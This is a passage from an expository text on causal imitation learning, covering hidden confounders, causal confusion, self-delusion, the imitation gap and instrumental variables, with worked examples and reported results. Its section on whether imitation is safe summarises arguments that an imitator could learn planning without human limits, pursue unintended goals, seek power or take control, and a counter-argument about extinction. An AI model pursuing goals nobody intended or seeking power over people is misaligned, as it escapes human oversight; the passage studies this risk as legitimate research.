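Driving involves many decisions in a row, and an early one can spoil a later one. Another of Kumor and colleagues' examples has two coin tosses, U₁ and U₂, both hidden from the learner. The demonstrator sees the first and sets X₁ = U₁. Then both she and the learner see Z = U₁ ⊕ U₂, and she sets X₂ = Z. The score is ¬(X₁ ⊕ X₂ ⊕ U₂). Her actions give X₁ ⊕ X₂ = U₂, so she always scores 1. The learner has to choose X₁ without seeing U₁, and Z later shows it only whether the two tosses agree, not what either of them was, so it scores 0.5 on average.

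An older backdoor test for sequences of actions passes this example, although copying fails. Kumor and colleagues' version rejects it. They start with the last action. If the learner can safely copy it, they replace the demonstrator's rule for that action with the learner's, redraw the diagram, and check the action before it. An action also passes if it has no effect on the outcome once the learner has taken over the later actions. For example, choosing the wrong lane does no harm if the car's next move depends only on what the car can see and puts it in the correct lane whichever lane it was in.

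In *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning*, Bareinboim, Zhang and Lee (2026) measured the effect of such mistakes in more typical cases by drawing 10,000 random models for each of four diagrams. In the diagram where the second action can make up for the first, learners that chose their inputs with the test missed the demonstrator's average score by 0.04 per cent, while learners that used everything visible missed it by 0.26 per cent. In a diagram that the test rejects, ordinary copying missed by 0.19 per cent. These losses are tiny compared with the drop from 1 to 0.5 in the hand-made examples, because the hidden variable usually doesn't matter much in a small random model.

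### The right reward and the wrong prediction

Bareinboim and colleagues show that inverse reinforcement learning doesn't avoid the problem, even though it learns what the driver wants and then plans its own actions. In their example, U is a coin toss that represents whether the front car is slowing down. The driver sees the front car's tail light and sets X = ¬U, and the distance between the cars is Y = X ⊕ U, where 1 is the good distance. The learner observes X and Y but not U. It is also given that the reward is αY for some positive α, so it doesn't have to infer what the driver wants.

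To plan, the learner needs to predict the distance that each action will produce. In the recordings, the distance is always 1, whether or not the driver accelerates, because she always picks the right action. The learner therefore concludes that every policy earns the full reward of α. It might then decide to accelerate all the time, which would earn only α/2. The learner mistakenly uses P(y | x), the distribution of distances when the driver chooses x, instead of P(y | do(x)), the distribution when the learner chooses x.

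When nothing is hidden, the same method can improve on the demonstrator. In a companion example, the distance Y equals X, and the driver sets X = 1 only 90 per cent of the time because she sometimes makes mistakes. A clone reproduces her mistakes, but a learner that knows a larger Y is better always sets X = 1.

| Average reward (as a multiple of α) | Driver | Clone | Inverse reinforcement learning |
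|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing hidden, driver sometimes slips | 0.9 | 0.9 | 1 |
| Front car's braking hidden | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

So a learner can have exactly the right values and still serve them badly because it misjudges what its actions will do. This problem differs from those Armstrong and Mindermann raise, and a better model of the driver's psychology would not solve it.

*Causal Imitation Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ruan, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) combines reward inference with the backdoor test. The learner finds a set of inputs that passes the test, then discards any it doesn't need, because an unnecessary input can make it impossible to predict a policy's results from the recordings. With the smallest sufficient set, the learner can compute how often each policy would produce each outcome.

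It then treats the choice of policy as a game against an opponent who picks the reward function:

ν* = min over π of max over R of ( E[R(Y)] − E_π[R(Y)] )

The first expectation is the demonstrator's reward and the second is the learner's. The opponent picks the reward function in a given family under which the learner falls furthest short of the demonstrator, and the learner picks the policy that makes this worst-case shortfall as small as possible. If ν* is zero or less, the learner does at least as well as the demonstrator under every reward function in the family, including the true one.

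Bareinboim and colleagues tried this in a simulation with two actions and five outcome features. The learner's only information about the reward was that it never falls when either of the first two features rises. The learner outperformed the demonstrator. A clone with inputs chosen by the test matched her, while ordinary cloning and ordinary IRL both did worse than she did. But the method requires a set of inputs that passes the test, so it can't help in the tail-light example, where no such set exists.

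### Planning for the worst case

All these repairs need a causal diagram of the task. *Causal Imitation for Markov Decision Processes* (2024), by Ruan, Zhang and colleagues, examines what a learner can do without a detailed diagram. It assumes only that the task is a series of states and actions, and that at each step some new hidden fact may influence the demonstrator's action, her reward and the next state.

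The recordings then don't determine the effect of an action, but they do limit it. Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1, and in a certain situation the driver brakes 80 per cent of the time, for an average reward of 0.9. If the learner always brakes there, it will earn 0.9 on the 80 per cent of occasions when she would have braked too. On the other 20 per cent, it could earn anything from 0 to 1. Its average reward is therefore between 0.72 and 0.92. In general,

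R̃(s, x) P(x | s) ≤ R(s, x) ≤ R̃(s, x) P(x | s) + P(not x | s)

where R̃ is the average reward when the demonstrator takes action x in state s, and R is the average when somebody sets x from outside. Similar limits apply to the probability of each next state. In the highway model, the limits for either action are 0.5 and 1, and the true value is 0.5.

Suppose the driver accelerates the other 20 per cent of the time and averages 0.6 when accelerating. Her overall average is 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.84. In the worst case, always braking earns 0.72 and always accelerating earns 0.12, so no mixture of the two can earn more than 0.72. More generally, Ruan and colleagues prove that if hidden facts can affect both the rewards and the next states, and the demonstrator takes each action at least some of the time, then there is a world that fits the recordings exactly in which every possible learner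 earns less than the demonstrator.

They then sampled 1,000 random decision problems of this kind. The learners almost always earned much less total reward than the demonstrator and rarely came within half a point of her total. This is more worrying than the tiny losses in Bareinboim and colleagues' random models, though the two results aren't directly comparable. In these decision problems, the hidden facts interfere at every step, so the losses can build up.

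The learner has a better chance if hidden facts affect only the rewards or only the next states. In the first case, the recordings still show correctly where each action leads, so the learner can make up for the missing information by steering towards situations where even the lowest possible reward is high. In the second case, the rewards are known, and the learner plans for the least favourable next states within the limits. Ruan and colleagues give an algorithm for each case, and each guarantees a match only if the worst-case gap it calculates is zero or less. When hidden facts affect the reward in a single-step task, the gap is always above zero, because the learner can't choose which situations to be in.

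The first algorithm beat ordinary cloning and a standard IRL method in a driving simulation where only the demonstrator knew whether the road was slippery. The second beat them in simulations based on intensive-care records.

Other methods look for traces of the hidden facts in the recordings. In *Deconfounding Imitation Learning with Variational Inference*, Vuorio, de Haan and colleagues (2022) train a model to infer what the demonstrator knew. In *Causal Imitation Learning under Expert-Observable and Expert-Unobservable Confounding*, Shao, Kleine Buening and Kwiatkowska (2025) separate facts that only the demonstrator saw from noise that nobody saw, and use the earlier part of each recording to correct for the noise.

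### A compass in the wind

Most of these tests involve a handful of variables and a few decisions. *Scalable Causal Imitation Learning* (Tagor, Li and Bareinboim, 2026) tests the approach on simulated robots that need hundreds or thousands of steps to cross a maze. In one task, the demonstrator knows which way a four-legged "ant" robot is facing. The learner has only a compass, and a hidden wind both disturbs the compass and pushes the robot around. If gusts from one direction are common in the recordings, the learner may associate a certain compass reading with a right turn, and then steer the robot into walls when the wind changes.

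The full backdoor test is impractical for tasks this long, because the set of inputs to check grows with every step. Tagor and colleagues assume that hidden influences last only a few steps and that the same causal rules apply throughout. These assumptions let them run the test on a short stretch of the task and reuse the result for the rest. The test shows that the learner should ignore the compass. In a second set of mazes, hidden earth tremors disturb a humanoid robot's vibration sensor, and the test shows that the learner should ignore that sensor too.

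The table gives the percentage of attempts that reached the goal after the hidden conditions had changed. The last two columns are for new methods that combine the test with more advanced forms of IRL.

| Task | Demonstrator | Ordinary clone | Clone with tested inputs | Causal SQIL | Causal IQ-Learn |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant, medium maze | 87.6 | 0.0 | 77.9 | 90.7 | 84.3 |
| Ant, large maze | 55.9 | 0.0 | 39.8 | 45.0 | 58.9 |
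| Humanoid, medium maze | 33.8 | 5.4 | 10.4 | 24.7 | 19.1 |
| Humanoid, large maze | 7.0 | 5.0 | 8.0 | 8.0 | 3.0 |

Tagor and colleagues report that, averaged over the four tasks, the better of the new methods achieved 91 per cent of the demonstrator's success rate, while the ordinary clone achieved 6 per cent. Most of the evidence comes from the ant mazes. In the large humanoid maze, even the demonstrator nearly always failed, so the differences there mean little.

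Choosing the right inputs was not enough. The clone with tested inputs made small errors that built up over a long run, until it reached places the demonstrations didn't cover. Because the robot's true direction remains hidden, these tasks also don't strictly pass the test for exact imitation. The learner still does well because its other sensors happen to be informative enough.

Before the wind changed, the IRL methods that used the compass did about as well as those that ignored it, and sometimes better. A developer who tested the robots only in the original conditions would have had no reason to prefer the safer ones. The learner still needs a designer who knows that wind affects the compass.

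### The light on the dashboard

A learner can rely on the wrong cue even when it can see the right one. De Haan, Jayaraman and Levine (2019), in *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning*, imagine training two clones on the same drives. One sees the road and the dashboard, which has a light that comes on when the driver brakes. The other sees the same pictures with the dashboard covered. The first clone learns to brake when the light is on, because the light predicts the driver's braking very well. But when the clone itself drives, the light comes on only after it has braked, so a pedestrian in front of the car doesn't make it start braking. The second clone has to rely on the road, and it drives well.

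This is *causal confusion*. In the drone example, the learner couldn't see the tail light, which was a cause of the driver's action. Here the learner can see the dashboard light, but that light is an effect of her action. Covering the dashboard improves the clone, but hiding more of the drone's footage would not reveal the tail light.

De Haan and colleagues reproduced the effect in several simple control tasks and video games by adding the demonstrator's previous action to the learner's inputs. In Pong, this made the learner better at predicting the demonstrator's moves but worse at playing. They also cite earlier results by Wang and colleagues from a realistic driving game. A clone given the car's recent path predicted held-out demonstrations better than one without it, but it drove only about half as far (145 against 269) and had nearly twice as many collisions (6.5 against 3.4).

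Because the true cause is in the data, the learner can find it by experiment. If somebody switches the dashboard light on by hand, the driver doesn't brake, so the light can't be her reason. With n cues, there are 2ⁿ sets that she might be using. De Haan and colleagues train one network that can act on any of these sets, then narrow them down. They either ask the demonstrator what she would do in situations where the network's actions differ most from set to set, or run the network with different sets and see which ones earn the most reward. This wouldn't work for the drone, because none of the 2ⁿ sets contains the tail light.

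*Feedback in Imitation Learning* (2021) disputes the diagnosis, arguing that these failures are a form of *covariate shift*, in which the learner meets a different mix of situations from the one it trained on. The learner's own actions cause the shift. Once the car starts braking, its recent history looks like that of a braking driver, so it goes on braking. On this view, researchers can measure the shift and correct for it without searching for causes. The two accounts agree about what goes wrong on the road, and de Haan and colleagues also say that the wrong cue does harm only because the situations change.

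Neither account has produced a general solution. *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation* (2026) lists recent cases, including driving systems that learn that a stopped car stays stopped, and general-purpose robots that base their movements on the camera angle and ignore their instructions. Each case has needed either its own fix or the general but laborious method of asking the demonstrator for corrections while the learner acts.

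The same confusion can affect what a learner infers about people's values. The survey *Causal Machine Learning* (2022) describes experiments on three robot tasks in which a learner inferred a reward function from people's comparisons of different behaviours. It picked up the wrong features even with many comparisons. Demonstrations meant to teach let it learn from fewer examples but did not prevent the mistake.

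## The two-box problem: a learner that treats its own guess as knowledge

A learner that lacks a fact sometimes has to guess, and may then count its own guess as evidence about the fact. In *Shaking the foundations*, Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues (2021) call this *self-delusion* and explain it with a game. One of two boxes contains a prize and the other a frog, and both arrangements are equally likely. Somebody tells the demonstrator where the prize is, and she opens that box. The learner has an accurate statistical model of the game and of her behaviour, but nobody tells it where the prize is.

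Let θ be the box with the prize and a the box that the player opens. The learner's model works well while the learner only watches. Before the demonstrator acts, the learner gives each box a ½ probability of holding the prize. Once she opens box 1, the learner is certain that the prize is there, and it is right because she knew where the prize was.

Now the learner plays. The model predicts that she would open each box half the time, so the learner picks one at random, say box 1. If it updates its beliefs as it did when watching her, Bayes' rule gives

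P(θ = 1 | a = 1) = (1 × ½) / (1 × ½ + 0 × ½) = 1

It therefore expects the prize with probability 1, and it would have been just as certain about box 2.

The 1 and the 0 in this formula are P(a = 1 | θ = 1) and P(a = 1 | θ = 2), the probabilities that the *demonstrator* opens box 1 in each arrangement. They don't apply to a choice that the learner made blindly. Its own probability of picking box 1, which we can call q, was the same wherever the prize was. Treating the choice as an intervention therefore gives

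P(θ = 1 | do(a = 1)) = (q × ½) / (q × ½ + q × ½) = ½

and the learner expects the prize with probability ½, as it should. After it has seen what is in the box (o), the two rules are

P(θ | a, o) ∝ P(θ) × P(a | θ) × P(o | θ, a)

P(θ | do(a), o) ∝ P(θ) × P(o | θ, a)

The error comes entirely from the middle term, P(a | θ). A learner should include this term for the demonstrator's actions but not for its own.

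To know this, the learner needs to know what causes what. Ortega and colleagues point out that if the choice of a box determined where the prize went, a learner that chose box 1 could correctly conclude that the prize was there. Recordings of that game would look the same as recordings of the original, because the demonstrator finds the prize every time in both.

### Why losing can make the learner more confident

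The learner's first choice in the two-box game is no worse than any other, since nobody can do better than a ½ chance without information. The problem arises later, when the learner could have discovered that it was wrong. If it finds the frog, it has seen something its model gave probability 0, so applying Bayes' rule means dividing zero by zero. With the corrected rule, the learner concludes that the prize is in the other box.

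In noisier games, the false belief can last. Ortega and colleagues use a slot machine with five arms, one of which is best for the whole episode. The best arm pays out with probability 0.75 and the others with 0.25. The demonstrator knows which arm is best and pulls it 60 per cent of the time, and each of the others 10 per cent.

Suppose the learner tries arm 3 at random and wins nothing. The loss is evidence against arm 3, by a factor of three (0.25 versus 0.75). But a learner that conditions on its own choice also counts the pull as evidence for arm 3, by a factor of six (0.6 versus 0.1). Together, the two updates double the learner's odds that arm 3 is best.

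| Probability that arm 3 is best | Before the pull | After a loss | After a win |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learner counts its own choice as evidence | 20% | 33% | 82% |
| Learner treats its choice as an intervention | 20% | 8% | 43% |

The deluded learner chooses arm 3 again with probability 0.27, up from 0.2, and counts each repetition as new evidence. The corrected learner's probability of choosing it again falls to 0.14.

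The corrected learner chooses its next action with probability

P(a | do(past actions), observations) = Σ_θ P(a | θ) × P(θ | do(past actions), observations)

A simple method is for the learner to pick one hypothesis at random, weighted by current probability, and do what the demonstrator would do if that hypothesis were true. This is *Thompson sampling*, an established way to balance trying new options against repeating ones that have worked. Hypotheses that lead to losses become less probable, so the learner acts on them less often, and under broad conditions its behaviour converges to the demonstrator's.

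Ortega and colleagues show three runs of 20 rounds for each rule. In the last five rounds, the corrected learners chose the best arm 14 times out of 15. Of the deluded learners, one found the best arm, and the other two kept returning to a wrong one. Six runs are only an illustration, but later experiments showed the same pattern.

Models trained on recordings labelled with their results make a similar mistake when asked for a good result. In the recordings from Ana's car, every 20-minute journey went over the bridge on a clear morning. If someone asks the model for a 20-minute journey, it will therefore take the bridge, even on mornings when the bridge is blocked and the journey takes 60 minutes. The request carries no information about the traffic, but the model acts as if it meant the bridge was clear.

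### When the error does no harm

If the boxes had glass lids, the learner could see the prize, so treating its own choice as evidence would not change its beliefs. Conditioning and intervening would give the same predictions. Ortega and colleagues think the observations in many practical domains are informative enough to keep the error small. The error is likely to matter more when the observations are ambiguous, for example when a chatbot reads its own earlier sentences as if a well-informed person had written them.

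Vuorio and colleagues add that the error is largest when the demonstrator is consistent and the environment is noisy, so a better demonstrator can make it worse. If the demonstrator at the slot machine pulled the best arm 96 per cent of the time and each of the others 1 per cent, a losing pull would multiply the deluded learner's odds by 32 instead of 2.

### Learning from what the demonstrator would have done

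An ordinary clone learns the wrong rule because the demonstrator made every choice in the training data. Ortega and colleagues propose training the learner with two kinds of signal. For observations they use *factual teaching*, in which the learner predicts what will happen next and training penalises it according to the probability it gave the actual outcome.

For actions, they use *counterfactual teaching*. The learner predicts what the demonstrator will do, samples its own action from that prediction and carries it out. The demonstrator, who knows θ, then reveals what she would have done, and the learner's penalty is −log of the probability it gave to her action. The game continues from the learner's action, not hers.

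Suppose the learner opens box 2 and finds the frog, and the demonstrator says she would have opened box 1. Over many such games, the learner's own choices are unrelated to what she says next, but the frog reliably predicts it. The network therefore learns to ignore the choices and use the frog. Ortega and colleagues prove that a flexible enough network trained this way converges to the corrected rule.

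The procedure resembles DAgger, an older algorithm that lets the learner act, asks the demonstrator what she would have done in the situations it reached, and adds her answers to the training data. DAgger was meant to prepare learners for situations the demonstrations didn't cover. When the demonstrator has information the learner can't see, asking her also corrects an error that no amount of ordinary recordings would remove.

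Recordings alone don't provide these answers. If the demonstrator opened box 1 in a recording and the learner picks box 2, the recording doesn't show what would have happened next. Switching to a recording that starts with box 2 doesn't help, because the prize was in box 2 in all of those. The learner would then win every time in training but only half the time in reality. Ortega and colleagues left learning from recordings alone as an open problem and said it would need assumptions about the hidden fact.

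### One problem or two?

Ortega and colleagues say in a footnote that self-delusion is unrelated to "observational confounding". They appear to mean misleading correlations in what the learner sees, such as the one between a driver's braking and the dashboard light it turns on. Shao and colleagues instead treat both self-delusion and causal confusion as special cases of one framework.

There is a good case for a common framework. Bareinboim and colleagues' learner knew the right reward but couldn't see the front car braking. Like the learner with the boxes, it expected certain success from an action that would succeed half the time. Self-delusion differs in that it carries over into later decisions, through the learner's memory of what it has done.

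The framework doesn't necessarily prevent the delusion, though. Shao and colleagues' learner tries to match the demonstrator's average action given the recorded history, which includes her earlier actions. Once the learner is in control, that history contains its own actions instead. Ortega and colleagues' warning still seems to apply wherever the demonstrator's actions were the main clue to the hidden fact.

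### Hidden facts that stay fixed

A learner can recover from mistakes on the slot machine, because the best arm stays the same and a bad pull does no lasting damage. *Sequence Model Imitation Learning with Unobserved Contexts* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2022) studies tasks like this, in which a hidden fact is fixed for a whole episode and the learner can gradually work it out. Engineers often give a learner its recent history to help it do so, but in self-driving research they have repeatedly found that the learner then just repeats its last action, whether steering, braking or accelerating. Swamy and colleagues call this *latching* and trace it to the extra term in Bayes' rule.

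They simulated many versions of the five-armed slot machine for 2,000 rounds each. A learner that treated its choices as interventions matched the demonstrator whenever the feedback contained any information. One that conditioned on its choices matched her in some versions, but in others it repeated its first choice and was right only one time in five. Small changes in the game could make it fail. This may be because the effect of a loss depends on how often the feedback is misleading. In the earlier example, if that were 5 per cent of the time instead of 25, a loss would cut the deluded learner's odds to about a third instead of doubling them.

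Their theorems compare the learner's long-run average reward with the demonstrator's. If a learner trains on its own behaviour, its early mistakes stop mattering, provided that its later errors shrink to zero and it can recover from a mistake. For a clone, the bound on the gap between the two rewards depends on the sum of all its errors, so a bad start can lower its reward for the rest of the episode. To train on its own behaviour, the learner needs either a demonstrator who answers questions or a real or simulated environment in which it can compare its results with the demonstrator's.

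Swamy and colleagues also tested simulated robots that had to run at a certain speed. The demonstrator knew the target speed, but in one task the learner knew only whether it was going too fast or too slowly. A clone performed worse when it was given the last five time steps. A learner trained with DAgger showed no sharp decline when given the same history, and it eventually predicted the demonstrator's actions better than one without it.

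Vuorio and colleagues wanted to avoid questioning the demonstrator. They imagine human drivers who slow down because the forecast warns of ice. A car that copies them but can't see the forecast may conclude from its own speed that there can't be any ice.

In their method, the learner first acts in the environment and trains a model to infer the hidden fact from what its actions lead to. Because it chose those actions without knowing the fact, the model can't learn to treat the actions themselves as clues. The learner then runs this model on the recorded demonstrations to estimate what the demonstrator knew in each one, and clones her behaviour given that estimate. The method needs no answers from her and no rewards, but the learner must practise in the environment.

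On the slot machine, an ordinary clone with memory closely followed the deluded rule, and the new method followed the corrected one. Vuorio and colleagues also tested a lunar lander whose engine controls might be swapped, a robot with a hidden target speed, and another with a hidden destination. Their method clearly beat ordinary cloning on these three tasks. It matched DAgger on two and came close on the third, where the robot sometimes set off in the wrong direction. A standard form of inverse reinforcement learning beat the clone only on the lunar lander task, although such methods can in theory solve the problem.

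They also prove that recordings alone can be enough, which partly answers the question that Ortega and colleagues left open. The proof needs infinitely many recordings of infinite length. In each one, the hidden fact stays fixed and the demonstrator tries every action in every state again and again, so the recording shows what every action does under that fact. The demonstrator at the slot machine comes close to trying everything because she sometimes pulls the wrong arms, but a demonstrator who always opens the right box never shows what happens when the wrong one is opened. Assuming a fixed fact is also restrictive, as Vuorio and colleagues acknowledge, since a road may be icy for only a short stretch.

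### Looking where the demonstrator never looked

Correct beliefs don't guarantee a good policy. Suppose the prize is worth 1 point and the frog 0, and looking inside a box before choosing deducts 0.1 points. A learner that looks first always finds the prize and scores 0.9, while one that guesses averages 0.5. The demonstrator already knows where the prize is, so she never looks.

A clone won't look either. A learner that uses Thompson sampling won't look because it only does what the demonstrator would do under some hypothesis, and she wouldn't look under any of them. Asking her doesn't help, since she just says which box she would open. A learner can work out that looking is worthwhile if it has inferred that she wants the prize and knows that it doesn't know where the prize is. But if it assigns probability 1 to its guess being right, it will see no reason to look.

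Recent research on this *imitation gap* mostly uses another AI system as the demonstrator. Developers train the demonstrator with information that the learner won't have, such as a full map, and then train the learner to copy it. *Guided Policy Optimization under Partial Observability* (2025) calls such a demonstrator "inimitable", because the learner can learn only the average of its actions. In *Imitation Learning for Combinatorial Optimisation* (2026), one expert program for scheduling patients knows which patients will arrive later. A learner without this knowledge can't reproduce the expert's decisions, however well it is trained.

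*RAIL* (Mammadov, Zuidberg Dos Martires and Stork, 2026) uses tasks in which the learner has to search. In Corners, the player starts in the middle of a grid and must reach one of the four corners. The demonstrator knows which corner and walks straight there, while the learner has to try them. In TunnelVision, the demonstrator sees obstacles on every side, but the learner sees only the three squares in front of it and has to turn round to check the rest. The table gives the percentage of attempts that succeeded.

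| Task | Cloning | DAgger | Reinforcement learning, no demonstrator | RAIL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corners | 24 | 38 | 100 | 100 |
| TunnelVision | 12 | 15 | 100 | 100 |
| CollectHealth (3D navigation) | 28 | 84 | 78 | 98 |

DAgger's results in the first two tasks show that questioning a demonstrator is of limited use when she never needed to search. Learners that ignored her and learned from rewards did far better. When Mammadov and colleagues gave the learners the same information as the demonstrator, all the imitation methods matched her or came close, so the missing information probably caused their earlier poor results.

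RAIL changes the demonstrator instead of the learner. It trains two networks to turn the demonstrator's and the learner's views of the same moment into matching descriptions. Facts that only one of them can see don't help the descriptions match, so they tend to drop out. The demonstrator then learns the task from this shared description, so it has to search too. In Corners, Mammadov and colleagues tried to predict the target corner from the demonstrator's description and were right 25.4 per cent of the time, about as often as by guessing.

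*Teacher-Student Representational Alignment for Reinforcement Learning-Driven Imitation Learning* (2026) also hides private information from the demonstrator. *Racing the Clock* (2026) trains systems to search for objects and compares demonstrations from an expert that knows where the object is with demonstrations from an expert that has to search room by room.

These methods are hard to apply to learning what people value. RAIL needs a known reward to train the demonstrator, while a learner of human values is meant to infer the reward. A developer also can't retrain a person to forget what she knows, but may sometimes be able to record her working with only the information the learner's sensors provide.

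### Is imitating people a safe design?

In *Imitation learning considered unsafe?* (2019), Krueger questions one reason some researchers favour imitation, which is that a system that acts like a person should be no more dangerous than a person. People plan, so a flexible system that learns to predict their decisions should learn something close to their planning process, though probably not an exact copy. A person might look only a few years ahead or want only a limited amount of something, and the system might learn a version of the person's planning without those limits. It could then pursue goals that nobody intended, and seek power to achieve them. Krueger was very unsure how much this matters, and allowed that small mistakes in imitation might be harmless.

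Cohen and Hutter (2025), in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, argue that advanced imitators would probably not cause human extinction. No human has ever gained total control over humanity, and very few people with such control would accept extinction. A system that took control and let humanity die out would therefore be a very poor imitation of a person. They take Krueger's argument to be that "achieve this goal optimally" is a simpler explanation of some behaviour than "achieve it as a human would". They reply that a predictor has to fit all of its data, and even people's most careful work looks nothing like taking over the world to ensure success.

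This reply is strong if the learner weighs each explanation against all the evidence. It is less conclusive for a neural network partway through training, which might learn to plan before it learns how people limit their plans. There are also no records of how people behave when they could take total control.

The argument covers only pure imitation. In *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, Cohen, Hutter and colleagues (2025) point out that developers train leading language models further with reinforcement learning, while penalising them for moving too far from a model that only predicts. They show that this penalty becomes unreliable when the predictive model is a Bayesian imitation of a trusted policy.

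In *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2021) had already designed an imitator with formal guarantees. It keeps several plausible models of the demonstrator and gives each action the lowest probability that any of them gives it. With the remaining probability, it asks her to act. If one model gives A probability 0.7 and B 0.3, and another gives each 0.5, the imitator chooses A with probability 0.5 and B with 0.3, and asks her with probability 0.2. In a simulated travel agency, it asked about 487 times in 32,768 steps, averaged over 20 runs, and never lost a client.

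They prove that the imitator asks the demonstrator less and less often, and that events which would be extremely unlikely with her in charge remain unlikely with the imitator in charge. The imitator updates its beliefs about her only from her actions, not its own, so it avoids self-delusion. The proof assumes that her true policy is among the models the imitator considers, and that an action has the same effect whoever chooses it.

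Hidden information can break this last assumption. Suppose somebody moves the prize at random before each round and tells only the demonstrator. In the history the imitator can see, the demonstrator opens each box half the time. The imitator's models will come to agree on this, so it will almost stop asking her and start choosing a box at random. It will then find the frog in about half the rounds, although she never would. This doesn't contradict the theorem, because the same choice now has different results depending on who makes it.

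Neither side of the dispute deals with this case. Krueger mentions that a person may know things about the context that the learner doesn't, but only as one reason the learned solution might look very different. Cohen and Hutter don't consider it in their main argument or their reply to Krueger. Their conclusion about extinction may well still hold, since missing a fact that a person knew doesn't by itself give an imitator a plan to take over the world. But the imitator can still cause accidents that the person would have avoided, even if it copies her perfectly as far as its data can show.

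## Airline ticket prices: recovering a pricing rule from past decisions

In the two-box game, the demonstrator knew everything that mattered and only the learner was missing a fact. Real decisions can also involve factors that neither the demonstrator nor the learner knows about. Shao and colleagues give the example of an airline whose staff set profit margins on tickets, and a learner that tries to recover their rule from past prices. The staff know about seasons and events that the data leave out. Fluctuating operating costs are also missing from the data, and the staff don't know their current level when they choose a margin, but these costs affect both the airline's profit and the price it finally charges.

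If the staff charge more during a festival, that is part of their skill, so the learner should try to infer from recent profits and prices whether a festival is on. The learner should leave the cost changes out of its rule, because they are not part of anyone's decision. They will move the learner's prices just as they moved the staff's, so including them would count them twice.

An example with invented numbers shows how this happens. Ignoring the seasons, suppose the staff's rule is to charge $50 plus the current profit per seat. Last month's record predicts a profit of either $10 or $20 this month. If costs rise by $5, the profit falls by $5 and the recorded price goes up by $5. If costs fall by $5, the reverse happens. The four combinations of predicted profit and cost change are equally common.

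| Profit predicted last month | Change in costs | Actual profit | Price under the staff's rule | Recorded price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $10 | +$5 | $5 | $55 | $60 |
| $10 | −$5 | $15 | $65 | $60 |
| $20 | +$5 | $15 | $65 | $70 |
| $20 | −$5 | $25 | $75 | $70 |

A clone learns the average recorded price for each profit: $60 at a profit of $5, $65 at $15 and $70 at $25. It therefore estimates that the staff charge 50 cents more for each extra dollar of profit. The true figure is a dollar, and more records would not correct the error. If rising costs then cut the profit to $5, the clone sets a price of $60, the costs add another $5, and the passenger pays $65 instead of $60.

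### Instrumental variables

Economists have a standard tool for removing hidden influences like this, which goes back to a 1928 book by Philip Wright on tariffs on animal and vegetable oils. Shao (2025), in *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees*, explains it with a different question about air tickets, which is how a higher price affects sales. Holidays raise both prices and sales, so someone who looks only at the records may conclude that raising prices attracts passengers. Economists can use the price of fuel to isolate the effect of ticket prices, because it changes those prices but is unrelated to how many people want to fly.

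Suppose a flight normally costs $100 and sells 200 seats, and every extra dollar on the price loses one passenger. Holidays add $80 to the price and bring 150 extra passengers, and expensive fuel adds $20 to the price. If holidays and expensive fuel each occur half the time, independently, there are four equally common cases:

| | Cheap fuel | Expensive fuel |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary week | $100, 200 seats | $120, 180 seats |
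| Holiday | $180, 270 seats | $200, 250 seats |

The best straight line through these four points rises by 0.76 passengers per dollar, which has the wrong sign. Comparing the columns gives the right answer. With cheap fuel, the average price is $140 and the airline sells 235 seats on average. With expensive fuel, the averages are $160 and 215 seats, so raising the price by $20 loses 20 passengers. Holidays don't distort this comparison because they are equally common in both columns.

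The price of fuel is an *instrumental variable*, or instrument, for the effect of ticket price on sales. An instrument must be unrelated to the hidden influence, must change the variable whose effect we want to measure, and must affect the result only through that variable. If expensive fuel also persuaded people to fly instead of drive, the last condition would fail and the estimate would be wrong.

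### Using the past as an instrument

The learner that copies the airline's staff can't see costs, so it can't use them as an instrument, but it can use last month's record. In the first table, the average profit is $10 and the average price is $60 when last month's record predicted the lower profit, and they are $20 and $70 when it predicted the higher one. The price therefore rises by a dollar for each dollar of profit, as in the staff's rule. This month's change in costs cancels out because it is unrelated to last month's record.

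To include the seasons, let a_t be the recorded price at step t, s_t the profit, u_t what the staff know about seasons and events, and n_t the effect of costs on the price, which averages zero. The history h_t contains all the profits and prices up to and including s_t. Shao and colleagues assume that the recorded action is the demonstrator's rule plus noise:

a_t = π_E(s_t, u_t) + n_t

The learner can't see u_t, so it aims for the average of what the staff would choose given the history:

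π_h(h_t) = E[π_E(s_t, u_t) | h_t]

A clone that uses the history learns something else:

E[a_t | h_t] = π_h(h_t) + E[n_t | h_t]

The last term is not zero, because the current profit and recent prices contain traces of the costs. But suppose that cost effects k steps apart are unrelated. The learner can then group its records by the history that ended k steps earlier, h_{t−k}, and average over each group. The cost term averages to zero, which leaves

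E[a_t − π_h(h_t) | h_{t−k}] = 0

So the learner needs a rule whose errors average zero after every such earlier history. If those histories are informative enough about the present, only one rule meets this requirement.

Shao and colleagues' algorithm, DML-IL, estimates this rule in two stages. It first trains a model to take the record up to k steps ago and generate plausible profits and prices up to the present. It then trains a second network, the policy, on these generated histories, aiming for the policy's average price over the possible continuations to match the average price that really followed the earlier history. The algorithm uses generated continuations because the real recent history reflects the same cost changes that moved the recorded price. The history up to k steps ago still contains clues about the season.

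### Wind and the quadcopter pilot

*Causal Imitation Learning under Temporally Correlated Noise* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2022) introduced this use of past states in imitation learning. Its example is a pilot trying to fly a quadcopter straight in a persistent wind. A gust from the right pushes the quadcopter to the left and is still turning it left a moment later, so in the recordings the quadcopter tends to turn further left when it is already on the left. A clone trained on these recordings learns to steer left when it is on the left, and it swerves more than the pilot did.

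Here the demonstrator has no private knowledge, and each gust affects only two consecutive actions, so the previous state can serve as the instrument. If the designer has a simulator, one of their algorithms, DoubIL, uses it to generate fresh states from past ones. The other, ResiduIL, needs only the recordings and treats learning as a game:

min over π of max over f of E[ 2(a_t − π(s_t)) f(s_{t−1}) − f(s_{t−1})² ]

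The opponent f is used to predict the policy's error from the previous state. If its predictions succeed, the policy is systematically wrong and has to change. Once only noise is left in the error, f can no longer predict it from the previous state.

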